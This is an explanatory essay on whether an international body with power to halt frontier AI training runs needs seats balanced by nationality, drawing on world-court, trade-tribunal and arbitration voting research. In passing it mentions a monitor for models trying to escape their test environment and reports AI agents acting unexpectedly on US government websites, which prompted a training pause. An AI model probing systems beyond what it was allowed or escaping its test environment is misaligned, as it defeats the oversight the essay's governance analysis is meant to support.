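# Does an International Safety Veto Need Nationality Balance for States to Accept It?

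## What is an international safety veto, and what would it mean for states to accept one?

An international safety veto is the power of a body above any one state to stop an activity on safety grounds, with decisions that bind the states taking part. The idea has gained attention through proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some of which would let an international body decide whether developers may train the largest systems. Much of the difficulty is deciding who sits on the body. States may obey it only if they regard some of its members as their own, but if governments share out the seats by nationality, they may weaken the judgement the body exists to provide.

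Suppose the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan agree to build one very large AI model together. The data centre is in the United States, American firms supply most of the chips, and the agreement gives American users first access to the model. Three months into training, the project's safety body finds a fault in the software that monitors the model for attempts to escape its test environment. It orders the operators to stop training until they fix the fault, which may take two months. The American government objects. Its engineers think the fault is minor, the idle machines cost a great deal, and the delay benefits China, whose own companies are still training models outside the project.

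The last complaint would have some basis. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a two-month stop would use up at least a sixth of the American lead, and perhaps a third. No such six-state project exists. The nearest proposal is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which describes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out "frontier" training runs, meaning the largest yet attempted.

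### Forbidding and withholding approval

A safety veto is a standing power, and a halt order, like the one in the example, is a single use of it. The body holds this power and uses it to block a state, whereas a veto in the United Nations (UN) Security Council belongs to one state, which uses it to block the others.

A hold point is a step that may not begin until the safety body approves it. The term comes from engineering. The builder Hutchies, in *Hold and Witness Points*, contrasts it with a witness point, where an inspector may observe but the work may go on regardless. Nuclear regulators use hold points too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that writes nuclear safety standards, notes in a draft guide, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), that each stage of a nuclear plant's life, from siting to decommissioning, may contain one or more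 hold points. In an AI project, the safety body might place one before the training run starts, another at a set amount of computation, and a third before the finished model gets access to the internet.

A power to forbid and a power to withhold approval differ in what happens when the safety body cannot decide. Suppose a body of six members splits three against three over the American run. If the body has only a power to forbid, it lacks the majority to order a stop, so the run continues. If the run has reached a hold point and needs the body's approval to continue, it has to wait. This difference matters a good deal for any body whose seats are divided evenly between rival states. The two powers also place the burden of proof on different parties. The IAEA recommends that a regulator authorise a nuclear activity only after confirming that it poses no undue risk, so the operator has to make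 the case for proceeding. Under a power to forbid, the safety body has to make the case for stopping.

The American government in the example could defy a halt order by letting the machines run, but to defy a hold point it would have to start something that everyone knows it is not allowed to start. A hold point also costs less to obey, because the operators know its date in advance and can plan around it, whereas a halt order comes after the money has been spent.

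Regulators often have the power both to withhold approval beforehand and to stop an activity later. In the IAEA's scheme, a national regulator grants licences in steps and may later suspend or revoke one. Belfield foresees regulators who approve large training runs beforehand and halt those that break the rules. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above one size and require approval for a band of runs below it.

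### Who can stop a training run now

Several developers stopped or delayed frontier training in 2026, each by its own decision. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It acted after a security incident and early signs that a coming model might reach the company's own "critical" level of hacking ability. It also delayed its largest planned run until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour. This amounts to a hold point at which the company is both applicant and regulator. OpenAI also adopted a rule that favours stopping in cases of doubt. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30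 minutes that the alarm is false.

In late September OpenAI again halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on American government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Anthropic then delayed the first large training phase of its next model by at least six weeks. The company said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if needed, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. This is a waiting period rather than a hold point, because nobody has to approve anything when the 14 days end.

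António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem while they remained "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But as of early December 2026, no international body appears to have the power to order a training run to stop. The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss it. Neither issues orders. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a few AI companies and their host governments control "the brakes". Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of both bodies, said in the same article that member states can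 review them, and perhaps strengthen them, only in 2027 or 2028.

The Security Council can bind states, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block its decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), UN Secretary-General Guterres was still asking governments at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to create a framework with independent oversight by the following year. The same article describes the agreement signed in September by a group of technology executives, whom President Trump had brought together, as mainly self-regulation. Nobody can therefore observe how states respond to an international halt order in AI, so the evidence has to come from courts, inspectorates and other supervisory bodies.

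### Joining, obeying and staying

For a state, "accepting" a safety veto can mean three things. It can mean joining the arrangement, which gives the body its power. It can mean obeying an order to halt something the state wanted to do. And it can mean staying in after experiencing such a loss, when the state could leave. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others, because the state decides at different moments, with different knowledge and often through different people.

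A government deciding whether to join does not know which orders will come or whom they will affect, but one that receives a halt order knows what it stands to lose. A government may also join for reasons that have little to do with the safety body. Belfield, for example, would make access to advanced chips the main reward for taking part, and a state that joins for the chips has shown little about how it would respond to a halt order.

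Records of obedience need the same caution. States that expect costly orders may never join, so the members with clean records may be those that had least to fear. A safety body that doubts whether a powerful member would obey may also order only what that member would have done anyway. One order that a powerful state strongly opposed but carried out would be stronger evidence of acceptance than many orders of that kind.

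Accepting a veto also means staying under it, since a state can obey once and then leave. The American government in the example might stop the run, repair the fault, and give notice that it will leave before the next run begins. It would keep the data centre, which stands on its soil. International courts have faced threats of withdrawal years after states joined them. Torbisco-Casals (2021), in *The legitimacy of international courts*, recalls that some African members of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, announced their withdrawal as the belief spread that the court was biased against their continent. Prominent British public figures pledged to take their country out of the European Court of Human Rights. Because a state that announces its withdrawal has not yet left, later sections treat threats and exits separately.

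### Perceived legitimacy

States may obey a safety body because they fear sanctions, want to keep the benefits of membership, or believe the body has the right to decide. Perceived legitimacy is this last belief, held by governments or citizens whether or not they like the decision. It is hard to measure because approval of a decision can look like belief in the body's right to make it. A government that praises the safety body for stopping a rival's run may only be pleased with the order.

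Torbisco-Casals distinguishes the moral rightfulness of an authority from the factors that lead people to believe in it, and adds that such beliefs can be unstable. A panel of excellent, impartial engineers might deserve obedience even if half the American Congress thinks China controls it. A panel whose members trade favours might be widely trusted until the favours are exposed. But rightfulness and belief also influence each other. Torbisco-Casals argues that when critics dispute a court's right to rule, the dispute can weaken the court's actual authority, and that a clearer justification can strengthen belief in it.

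Belief matters more between states than within them because international courts have very limited means of coercion. The safety body in the example is similarly limited, since it has no police and the switches are in the United States.

Nationality is only one possible source of such belief. Torbisco-Casals objects to judging the legitimacy of courts by how well they represent national constituencies, and gives more weight to the diversity of judges in gender, language, race and ethnicity. This objection may have less force for a body that judges the safety of a machine than for a human rights court, but people do not always trust someone just because they come from the same country.

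### Ways to fill the seats

The founders of a safety body could fill its seats in five main ways. The simplest is one seat per state, which would give the body in the example six members, one of them American. Every government would be represented, but the state most affected by an order would hold only one of the six seats. A second way is to balance blocs around the rivalry between the United States and China. Each might choose two members, with two more from the other four countries. Both arrangements are forms of nationality balance, which means sharing seats so that each main state or bloc has members it regards as its own.

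A body could also consist only of third-state members, people who are nationals of neither the state affected by a decision nor its rival. For an order against the American run, that rule would exclude Americans and Chinese and leave the British, French, Indian and Japanese members to decide. Who counts as a third-state member depends on the case, so an Indian member who qualifies here would not qualify in a dispute between India and China. Third-state members may also come from countries allied with one side, so the Chinese government might not consider a panel of British and Japanese experts neutral.

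Merit-only selection means choosing members for competence, regardless of nationality. In AI, the resulting panel would probably be unbalanced by nationality. Oweke, in Stokel-Walker's article, points to the gap in expertise between the leading companies and the governments that try to supervise them. Those companies are in a few countries, so a panel of the most knowledgeable people available might include many Americans, even if no one intended it.

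Finally, the partners could leave the decision to the host state's own regulator, as the members of ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, do with the French nuclear regulator and its hold points. This is not strictly an international safety veto, because the regulator belongs to one state, but it can have a similar effect if the other partners agree to be bound by it. In the AI example, however, the decision would go to an agency of the United States, the state with the most to gain from continuing.

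None of these methods settles how the members will vote. A delegate votes as their state wishes, while an independent member takes no instructions and uses their own judgement. The American or Indian member of the safety body could be either. A delegate may not need written orders from the capital if they hope for a second term or a government post at home. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because an independent American who sincerely thinks the fault is minor votes the same way an American delegate would. Only a vote against the member's own state clearly shows independence. A hybrid design has states nominate members under nationality balance, with rules meant to protect the members' independence when they decide.

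### The two positions

According to one view, states will accept halts only from a body that includes members they trust, and for a major power that means some of its own nationals. The evidence behind an order to halt AI work is likely to be technical, partly secret and open to dispute, so a government with no national on the body cannot easily tell an honest warning from a rival's manoeuvre. If one of its own experts has seen the evidence and confirms the fault, the government can believe the warning and defend the halt to its parliament and companies. Supporters of this view also argue that a state that leads in a strategic technology has little reason to place it under a panel of strangers. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the first seats on their treaty's governing council because no agreement would work without them. On this view, a body chosen without regard to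 nationality would protect nobody if the strongest states never joined it or defied its first burdensome order. The experts need not be government delegates, since one who has sometimes voted against the home government might reassure it more than one who never has.

The opposing view is that allocating seats by nationality turns safety decisions into bargaining. Members who owe their seats to governments have a reason to weigh those governments' interests, and colleagues who know this will start to trade, each agreeing to spare the other's runs. Halt orders would then fall on states without allies on the panel, or would not be issued at all. Trust would suffer too. Once everyone counts votes by nationality, the American government will read an order against it as the work of a hostile coalition, and will have less reason to obey than if independent engineers had found the same fault. Those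 who take this view often have in mind national safety regulators, whose decisions bind power companies that have no seat on the regulator's board. They can grant that a body without national seats is harder to set up, but they argue that a government can come to trust outsiders who publish their reasons, let it contest their findings and build a record of being right. They also argue that a body whose members can bargain away its veto is not worth joining.

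## Why might a state trust a halt only if its own nationals took part?

The main argument for nationality balance is that a state may believe a warning from its own national that it would dismiss from a rival. If the American member of the six-state safety body votes to stop the American training run, for example, Washington may take the fault seriously. Supporters add that a national member can explain the state's own systems to colleagues, guard against a hostile majority, warn the government early and help its leaders defend the halt at home.

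### Believable bad news

*The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) argues that a decision maker who already favours one option may do better to consult an adviser who leans the same way than a neutral one. In Calvert's model, each adviser recommends one course of action or another with fixed probabilities, which may lean to one side. The like-minded adviser usually recommends the expected option, and nothing changes. In the rare cases when the adviser recommends the opposite, the decision maker learns a great deal and may change course. This holds even if biased advice is no easier or more pleasant to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy and finds it especially relevant to leaders who must answer for their mistakes.

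To apply this to a halt order with invented numbers, suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that the fault is a real danger. It regards the American member as loyal, meaning that the member shares its reluctance to stop, with or without instructions. It expects such a member to vote for a halt in 40% of cases where the danger is real and 2% of cases where it is not. In 100 cases like this one, the member would vote to halt in 12 of the 30 dangerous cases and 1.4 of the 70 harmless ones. Since 12 of those 13.4 votes are right, a single halt vote from the member raises Washington's estimate from 30% to about 90%.

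If a member votes to halt in a share *a* of real dangers and a share *b* of harmless cases, the estimated chance of danger after a halt vote is 0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*). This estimate depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 20 for the loyal member, 9 for a third-state member whom Washington trusts, and only 1.5 for a member whom Washington suspects of hostility.

| Washington's view of the member | Votes to halt a real danger | Votes to halt a harmless run | Estimate of danger after a halt vote | Estimate after a vote to continue |
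|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| Suspected of hostility | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Trusted third-state member | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |

If Washington suspects the Chinese member of hostility, that member's vote to halt barely changes Washington's estimate of the danger. Washington can believe the same member's vote to continue, however, and that vote lowers the estimate to 10%. The absence of a halt vote from the loyal member is weak evidence of safety, because that member does not vote to halt in 60% of cases where the danger is real.

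Each member's usefulness depends on how sure the government must be of a danger before it accepts a halt. If it obeys whenever it thinks a real danger is more likely than not, a halt vote from either the loyal member or the trusted third-state member is enough. In 100 cases, 30 of them dangerous, the third-state member would then stop 27 dangers and seven harmless runs, while the loyal member would stop 12 dangers and one or two harmless runs. The government would accept the loyal member's vote but not the third-state member's only if it insisted on being between 79% and 90% sure. Such a government would have to regard a needless halt as nearly four times as bad as an unchecked danger, which is hard to defend if the danger is serious enough to justify a safety veto.

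However, these percentages describe what Washington believes about the members, and it may be wrong. Suppose it suspects that the Indian member would vote to halt 39% of harmless runs, when the true figure is 10%. That member's halt vote would then make Washington only 50% confident that the run was dangerous, however honest the member is. With a few more such suspicions, Washington would find the Indian member no more persuasive than the Chinese one. It would believe only the loyal member's warnings, even though that member misses most dangers.

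Putting both rivals on the body can produce a very persuasive warning, but Washington would learn almost nothing from the usual kind of split. If the American and Chinese members judge separately and both vote to halt, Washington's estimate rises to 93%, but they would agree on a halt in only 36% of real dangers. If the Chinese member votes to halt and the American votes to continue, the estimate is 28%, almost exactly where it started. The opposite split would raise it to 68%, but on these figures it would occur in fewer than two cases in 100.

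Nationality balance matters most where neither side believes that anyone is neutral. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) describes a similar pattern in arbitration. Governments that can agree on a neutral expert need only one arbitrator. Those that cannot may each appoint an arbitrator and let the two appointees choose a third. Each appointee's job is to make sure that the third does not favour the other side. About two-thirds of the arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 for which Posner and Yoo had this information used a commission of three or more people. On a safety body, the American and Chinese members might do more good by agreeing on trustworthy colleagues from other countries than by voting on halts.

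Adding a loyal member can also change what the other members are willing to reveal. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser who knows less, a better-informed adviser who is more biased, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually drops the informed adviser instead. If an Indian member knows less about training very large models than an American colleague, for example, India might sometimes learn more from the American alone than from both together.

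### Why a neutral person may have reason to exaggerate

Calvert's advisers do not choose whether to be honest, because their probabilities are fixed. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asked when a mediator with their own aims would tell the truth. Kydd starts by contrasting two attempts at mediation. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, correctly warned its rulers that Britain would fight, but they did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign, when Russian officials were warning that a ground invasion was coming, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Haig sympathised with Britain, while Russia was close to Serbia.

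Kydd argues that a state would not believe even a mediator who sympathises with neither side. In his model, one state holds something that another wants and does not know whether the other will fight for it. A mediator has some information about this, which may be wrong, and can pass it on before the state decides how much to concede. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to say "they will fight" whatever the truth, because that message produces a larger concession and a smaller chance of war. The state knows this and ignores the message.

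Kydd's illustrative values show how strongly a mediator who wants peace is tempted to lie. The state holds 60% of the disputed prize, and the mediator has learned, with a 40% chance of error, that the rival will probably not fight. By the formulas in Kydd's appendix, if the mediator reports this honestly, the state offers to keep half the prize and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator reports the opposite, the state keeps about 42% and the chance of war drops to about 3%. The mediator will prefer honesty only if they care about the state's share as well as peace. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means valuing the prize exactly as the state does, the mediator's bias must be at least about 0.78. Above about 1.38, the mediator values the state's share so much that they hide real threats.

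In the AI example, the risk of war becomes the risk of an accident, and the concession becomes the two months of lost training. An inspector who cares only about preventing accidents, and loses nothing from delay, has a reason to call every fault serious, so the American government can discount the inspector's warning even if the inspector has no link to China. A member who also wants the United States to keep its lead has some reason to report a minor fault as minor, so that member's report of a serious fault deserves more attention. Kydd's upper limit also applies, because a member who cares somewhat more about the lead than the government does may still be honest, but one who cares far more has a reason to hide dangers that the government would have wanted to halt training over.

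Kydd's model is most relevant to a safety body when the evidence is secret or open to dispute, or when the body is too new for anyone to have a reputation. The messages in the model are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener cannot check them. But if American engineers can reproduce the fault on their own machines, it hardly matters who reported it. Kydd's mediator also speaks only once, whereas the members of a safety body would vote many times and could build a record.

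The historical evidence for Kydd's argument is suggestive at best. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which states that challenged the status quo did worse when they were allied with the mediator, as the model predicts. But as Kydd acknowledges, many of those mediators were great powers that may have used rewards and threats on their allies. Kydd also notes a rival interpretation of the events of 1999, in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

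Kydd also explains why good mediators are rare. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked closely with British officials, but that closeness made him useless to Argentina. A safety body would have less of this problem when inspecting a state's own project, since an engineer from the American industry is likely to both sympathize with the American government and understand the machines. It would still face the problem when the evidence comes from a rival's laboratory or intelligence service.

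### Other things a national member can do

A national member can help colleagues understand the system they are judging, but this help does not require a vote. An American engineer may know that a monitoring program has a backup, or that a supposedly idle cluster is still running part of the model. Such knowledge may prevent a mistaken halt or expose an excuse that would fool outsiders. The body could hear the engineer as a witness rather than a member, and the members could then question the testimony more freely than they would a colleague's.

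One seat would not protect a state against a hostile majority. Posner and Yoo point out that a national judge on a permanent court can always be outvoted by judges with no connection to that judge's state. One American on a body of six could argue and dissent, but could not prevent an order that the other five wanted. Protection would require either enough seats to block a decision or a say in choosing the other members. With enough seats to block a halt order, the United States could protect dangerous runs as well as safe ones. A say in appointments would reduce the risk of a biased panel without giving any government control over a particular decision.

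A member of the body can also warn their government that a halt is coming. The operators might then repair the fault before the vote, or at least save their work and prepare to stop. Early notice makes an order easier to obey, but it also gives the government time to pressure other members or, at worst, to hide evidence. If the Chinese and American members both report to their capitals, their colleagues will soon stop speaking frankly in front of them. The body could avoid this by formally notifying every operator whose run it is examining, unless an inspection requires secrecy.

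A leader who stops an expensive national project must also justify the decision to the public. Opponents will say that the president has surrendered the American lead to a foreign committee. The president can answer that the committee's American member, who had strong reasons to let the run continue, voted to stop it. Myers's point about leaders who must answer for mistakes applies here. But this defence works only if the American member agrees with the order. In the numerical example, a loyal member's vote to continue lowers the estimate of danger to 21%, and opponents would cite that dissent. Surveys can test whether citizens accept foreign judgments more readily from a mixed bench.

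### Why the world court admits national judges

In 1920, ten jurists had to choose between these considerations when the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, asked them to draft a statute for the first permanent world court, the Permanent Court of International Justice. States had failed to create such a court at the Hague conference of 1907 because they could not agree on how to fill its seats. The jurists solved this problem by having the judges elected by both the League's Council, where the great powers had permanent places, and its Assembly, where every member had one vote.

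The committee then had to decide what to do when a judge's own country had a case. Ordinary judicial practice suggested that the judge should stand aside, which would have treated both parties equally. The committee instead kept them equal by letting the judge stay and allowing the other party a judge of its own nationality. It accepted that governments attach great importance to seeing one of their own on the bench, and it did not want them to keep their disputes away from the court. A national judge could also explain a country's law and legal thinking to colleagues from other traditions.

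The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, inherited the arrangement. No two of its 15 judges may come from the same country. A party with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint one for that case, called a judge *ad hoc*. Bosnia appointed Elihu Lauterpacht in its genocide case against Yugoslavia. In a 1993 opinion, he wrote that a judge *ad hoc* had a special duty to make sure the court fully considered every relevant argument for the party that had appointed the judge, though the judge need not agree with those arguments.

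The drafters' reasons concern states joining the court and being heard there, so they are weak evidence of whether a state will obey an order that harms its interests. The rule has little effect on a court of 15, because one or two national judges seldom decide the result, but on a safety body of six, two nationals would hold a third of the votes. A safety body that copied the ICJ's rule might therefore need more members, or might let the national take part in the discussion without voting.

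### Do tribunals work better when states control them?

Posner and Yoo take the case for state influence much further than the drafters of 1920 did. They define an independent tribunal as one whose members are institutionally separate from the states before it. Its members have fixed terms and protected salaries, and a state cannot refuse its jurisdiction from case to case. A dependent tribunal is made up of people the disputing states choose for one dispute and need never choose again. Many international lawyers assume that independence makes international courts more effective, as it seems to do for national courts. Posner and Yoo object that international courts, unlike national ones, have no police to enforce their judgments and no legislature that can change the law after a bad one.

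In their theory, a tribunal mainly supplies information. Two states that want to keep cooperating disagree about the facts or the meaning of a treaty, and each has a reason to hide whatever helps the other. A neutral tribunal can settle the question, and the loser complies if its future use of tribunals is worth more than what it has just lost. Arbitrators who hope for more appointments have a reason to stay within the range of results both states could accept. Judges with secure terms may instead follow their own ideals or the interests of other states, and the losing state may then ignore them. So dependence on *both* parties is supposed to keep the arbitrator neutral, which is different from having a majority loyal to one side.

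Posner and Yoo's evidence includes compliance with ICJ judgments, which varied with how the court got jurisdiction. The losing side complied in 12 of the 14 cases with a known outcome when both states had agreed to submit that particular dispute, in 9 of 15 when jurisdiction came from a clause in an earlier treaty, and in 4 of 10 when the states had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. Posner and Yoo also point to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which dealt with claims arising from the Iranian Revolution of 1979. It had three American, three Iranian and three other judges, and it resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims. However, the settlement had set aside some of Iran's frozen assets in a foreign bank to pay awards, so payment did not depend only on trust in the judges.

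None of this directly tests the value of national members. States have the same right to a national judge at the ICJ however a case arrives, so that right cannot explain why compliance fell from 86% to 40%. Consent to the particular case may explain it, or states may submit mainly the disputes they can accept losing, as Posner and Yoo acknowledge. Posner and Yoo also count as successful the dispute panels of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement before 1995, and give them the lowest possible score for independence. The disputing countries had a good deal of control over these panels, but under rules adopted in 1979 their citizens did not normally sit on them. Governments may have accepted panels without their own nationals because they had a say in choosing the members.

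Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that Posner and Yoo chose their evidence badly. Posner and Yoo set aside the two main European courts, which scored high on both independence and effectiveness, because they regarded Europe as a political community closer to a single state. They also left out at least 15 other international courts, all independent on their own scale. Helfer and Slaughter argue that states would stop creating and using such courts if the courts failed them, but they cite a count in which more than 80% of all cases before international tribunals up to 2002 came in the previous 13 years. This is good evidence that states will join independent bodies and bring cases to them, but weaker evidence that powerful states will obey them. Helfer and Slaughter concede that the effectiveness of the newer courts was not yet clear.

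Helfer and Slaughter object on theoretical grounds that a promise gains credibility only if the promising state does not control the judge. A government that can press the tribunal for a favourable ruling gives its partners little assurance. They accept that dependent tribunals may work well between two states, which can retaliate directly against each other. Retaliation is harder among many states, and a deal between two of them may harm the rest. In their example, two countries quarrel over a migratory fish, and a tribunal that wants to please both may let both catch too many, so other countries lose the fish.

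The AI example has features of both situations. The rivalry between the United States and China resembles a dispute between two states, and each country can threaten to leave or to speed up its own work. But if both want to continue risky runs, a body that depends on both has a reason to let them. Britain, India and countries outside the agreement would then share the danger without having accepted it. The same problem arises even when Washington and Beijing choose only moderate, well-qualified people, if those people need both governments' approval to keep their posts.

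Under what Helfer and Slaughter call constrained independence, states check judges by writing precise rules, screening candidates, controlling budgets and keeping the right to leave, but do not direct individual decisions. One of their examples is the World Trade Organization's seven-member Appellate Body, where the United States and the European Communities could in practice block candidates they considered biased or too adventurous. Such screening can reassure a government without giving its national a vote in its own case, but it also gives that government a way to disable the body. The United States later refused to agree to new appointments, and from December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals.

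## What happens to decisions when members act for their own states?

Governments that screen candidates, as they did for the Appellate Body, know roughly what kind of member they will get. Critics of nationality balance worry that, after the appointments, governments will trade their members' votes for favours and a body split into blocs will end up deciding nothing. Researchers have measured in some detail how often members side with their own state. Vote trades are harder to observe because the parties have good reason to hide them, and research on deadlock relies more on calculation than on data.

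### How often judges side with their own state

The longest record comes from the ICJ. In 2005 Miguel de Figueiredo and Eric Posner, who made the case for dependent tribunals with Yoo, studied the court's cases from 1946 to 2004. Judges voted for their home state, or the state that had appointed them, about 90% of the time. When neither state was a party, they tended to favour the party more like their home state in wealth, culture or political system.

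Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, repeated this analysis for 2005 to 2016. They took the 18 cases in which the judges voted on the substance of the dispute and coded each of the 270 votes as favouring either the applicant (the state that brought the case) or the respondent. Judges with no tie to either side split almost evenly, with 51% of their votes favouring the applicant. "Party judges", who were nationals of one of the parties or appointed by a party for the case, cast the other 35 votes, and 31 of these (89%) favoured their own side.

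The four exceptions matter more than the average because in each of them the whole court voted the same way. No party judge in the sample voted against their own side in a case that divided the bench. In Calvert's model, the argument for a loyal member depends on the rare vote against the home government. But when every other judge agreed, the losing government had little need of its own appointee's vote to see that it had lost. An American member's vote against the US government would be much more useful on a halt order that passed by four votes to three, and the ICJ data contain no example of a party judge casting such a vote in a close case.

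Judges seem to favour the state that appoints them as well as the state of their nationality. Thirty-three of the 35 party judges were judges *ad hoc*, who need not be nationals of the state that appoints them. Ukraine, for instance, appointed a French jurist, Jean-Pierre Cot, for its maritime dispute with Romania. Ma and Guo also cite an older count by Il Ro Suh, which covers the ICJ and its predecessor between 1922 and 1967. Suh found that about 91% of judges *ad hoc* supported their government's position, compared with about 70% of permanent judges. Permanent judges serve nine-year terms and hear many other cases, which may weaken their tie to the home state but not remove it.

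None of this proves that the judges voted against their convictions. When Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, the Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada, voted for Japan in 2014, but so did the judges from France, Morocco and Somalia. Nobody can tell from that vote how Owada would have voted if the whalers had been Norwegian. Governments also tend to appoint people whose legal views they know, so a judge's vote can be both sincere and predictable.

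Voting records also leave out disputes that never reached a vote. A state that expects to lose badly may settle first. This removes cases in which even a loyal judge might have voted against the state, so judges look more partisan than they are. The gap would probably be larger on a safety body, because no vote takes place when an operator repairs a fault on the day an inspector raises it. Voting records can also hide partisanship. A member who talks colleagues down from a two-month halt to a one-week pause, and then votes for the pause, appears independent.

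### Do governments choose partisans or create them?

Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, distinguishes two reasons why an appointee might favour the appointing side. A party can pick someone who already leans its way, which Puig calls a selection effect. Or the appointment itself can create the leaning, even in a person who is trying to be neutral, which is an affiliation effect. Partners in a safety body could solve a selection effect by finding fair-minded nominees, but an affiliation effect would bias those nominees too.

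Puig and Strezhnev (2017) point out in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* that past disputes cannot show whether arbitrators favor a party because it appointed them or because parties appoint arbitrators who already lean their way, since nobody assigns arbitrators to parties at random. They therefore ran an experiment on working arbitrators. Each participant read a short description of an invented dispute and decided how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration. Participants were randomly told either that one of the parties had appointed them or that the appointment was blind, so they did not know who had chosen them. Among 266 participants, those who knew which party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

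That is a large effect for a single detail in a hypothetical case, where participants had no fee at stake, no hope of another appointment and no acquaintance with the party concerned. But they also had no colleagues to argue with and no reputation to lose, and Puig accepts that the experiment cannot show how such leanings affect a whole panel's decision. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, goes further and considers most empirical claims about the bias of party-appointed arbitrators deeply flawed in substance and method. Rogers adds that some reliance on factors outside the law is inevitable, because the law often leaves more than one answer open.

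Arbitrators have discretion over costs, so one would expect any bias to show there. Whether a monitoring program failed a test is a question of fact, and engineers should agree on it whether or not they are loyal to a state. Deciding whether the failure is serious enough to stop a run worth billions of dollars takes more judgment, which makes it closer to the arbitrators' decision on costs.

### Evidence from a lottery

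A lottery chose three of the Appellate Body's seven members to hear each appeal, so chance determined whether a country that appealed had a compatriot on the panel. This provides better evidence than a survey. *Impartiality & US Influence in International Trade Courts* (Arias, 2023) used the lottery to study 148 reports that the body issued between 1995 and 2018. In those reports, the body ruled on 1,327 separate legal claims and accepted 26% of them.

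When the appealing country had a compatriot on the panel and its opponent did not, its chance of winning a claim rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect came from the United States. For other appellants, Arias found a difference close to zero. The United States won 40% of the claims the panel ruled on when one of the three members was American, and about 14% when none was. These percentages are based on fewer independent observations than the number of claims suggests, because the lottery ran once for each appeal and a single dispute can contain more than 50 claims.

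Arias's preferred explanation is American influence. Members served four-year terms and could seek a second, so the American member had a reason to please Washington during the first. The United States won 40% of its claims with an American in a first term and 28% with one in a last term, counting the claims on which the panel declined to rule. In 2011 the American government chose not to reappoint the American member, Jennifer Hillman. Arias repeats the view of two other scholars that she had probably not dissented often or forcefully enough from rulings against the United States. Hillman has since said of members that "you've checked your nationality at the door". She may have done so herself, and that may be why she was not reappointed.

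Other explanations are possible because the Appellate Body did not publish how individual members voted, and Arias can observe only that panels with an American decided differently. As Arias acknowledges, those panels may have been the fair ones, and panels without an American may have been prejudiced against the United States. An American member might also have corrected colleagues' mistakes about American law, as supporters of national members intend. Arias found no sign that panels whose members had mostly studied at American universities favored the United States more, but an American law degree does not necessarily teach someone how an American agency calculates a tariff.

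Whichever reading is right, one seat in three was enough to change results for the most powerful member. A great power may therefore have good reason to insist on its seat, and smaller partners may have good reason to fear how that seat will affect decisions.

### Where the bias was narrower

National loyalty seems to matter less at the European Court of Human Rights. In a 2008 study of the judges' dissents, Erik Voeten found no sign that they favoured governments allied to their own or countries with a similar legal culture. They differed mainly over how far a court should defer to governments on human rights, the sort of disagreement found on any national supreme court. He did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to support their own government when it was a party.

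Most cases at that court set a person against a state. A French judge who rules against Turkey gains nothing for France, and Arias reports that Voeten himself cautioned that geopolitics might matter more when states sue each other. An order to stop an American training run would help China by delaying the United States, even though it looks like a dispute between a regulator and an operator, the kind in which the European judges did well.

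Even judges with no connection to the parties in a dispute between states may not be neutral. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the ICJ's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale, with those who usually voted together close to each other, and compared it with a similar scale for countries based on UN General Assembly votes. The main division in both was between pro-Western and anti-Western positions. Judges whose home states disagreed more in the Assembly disagreed more on the court, and judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favour an anti-Western party.

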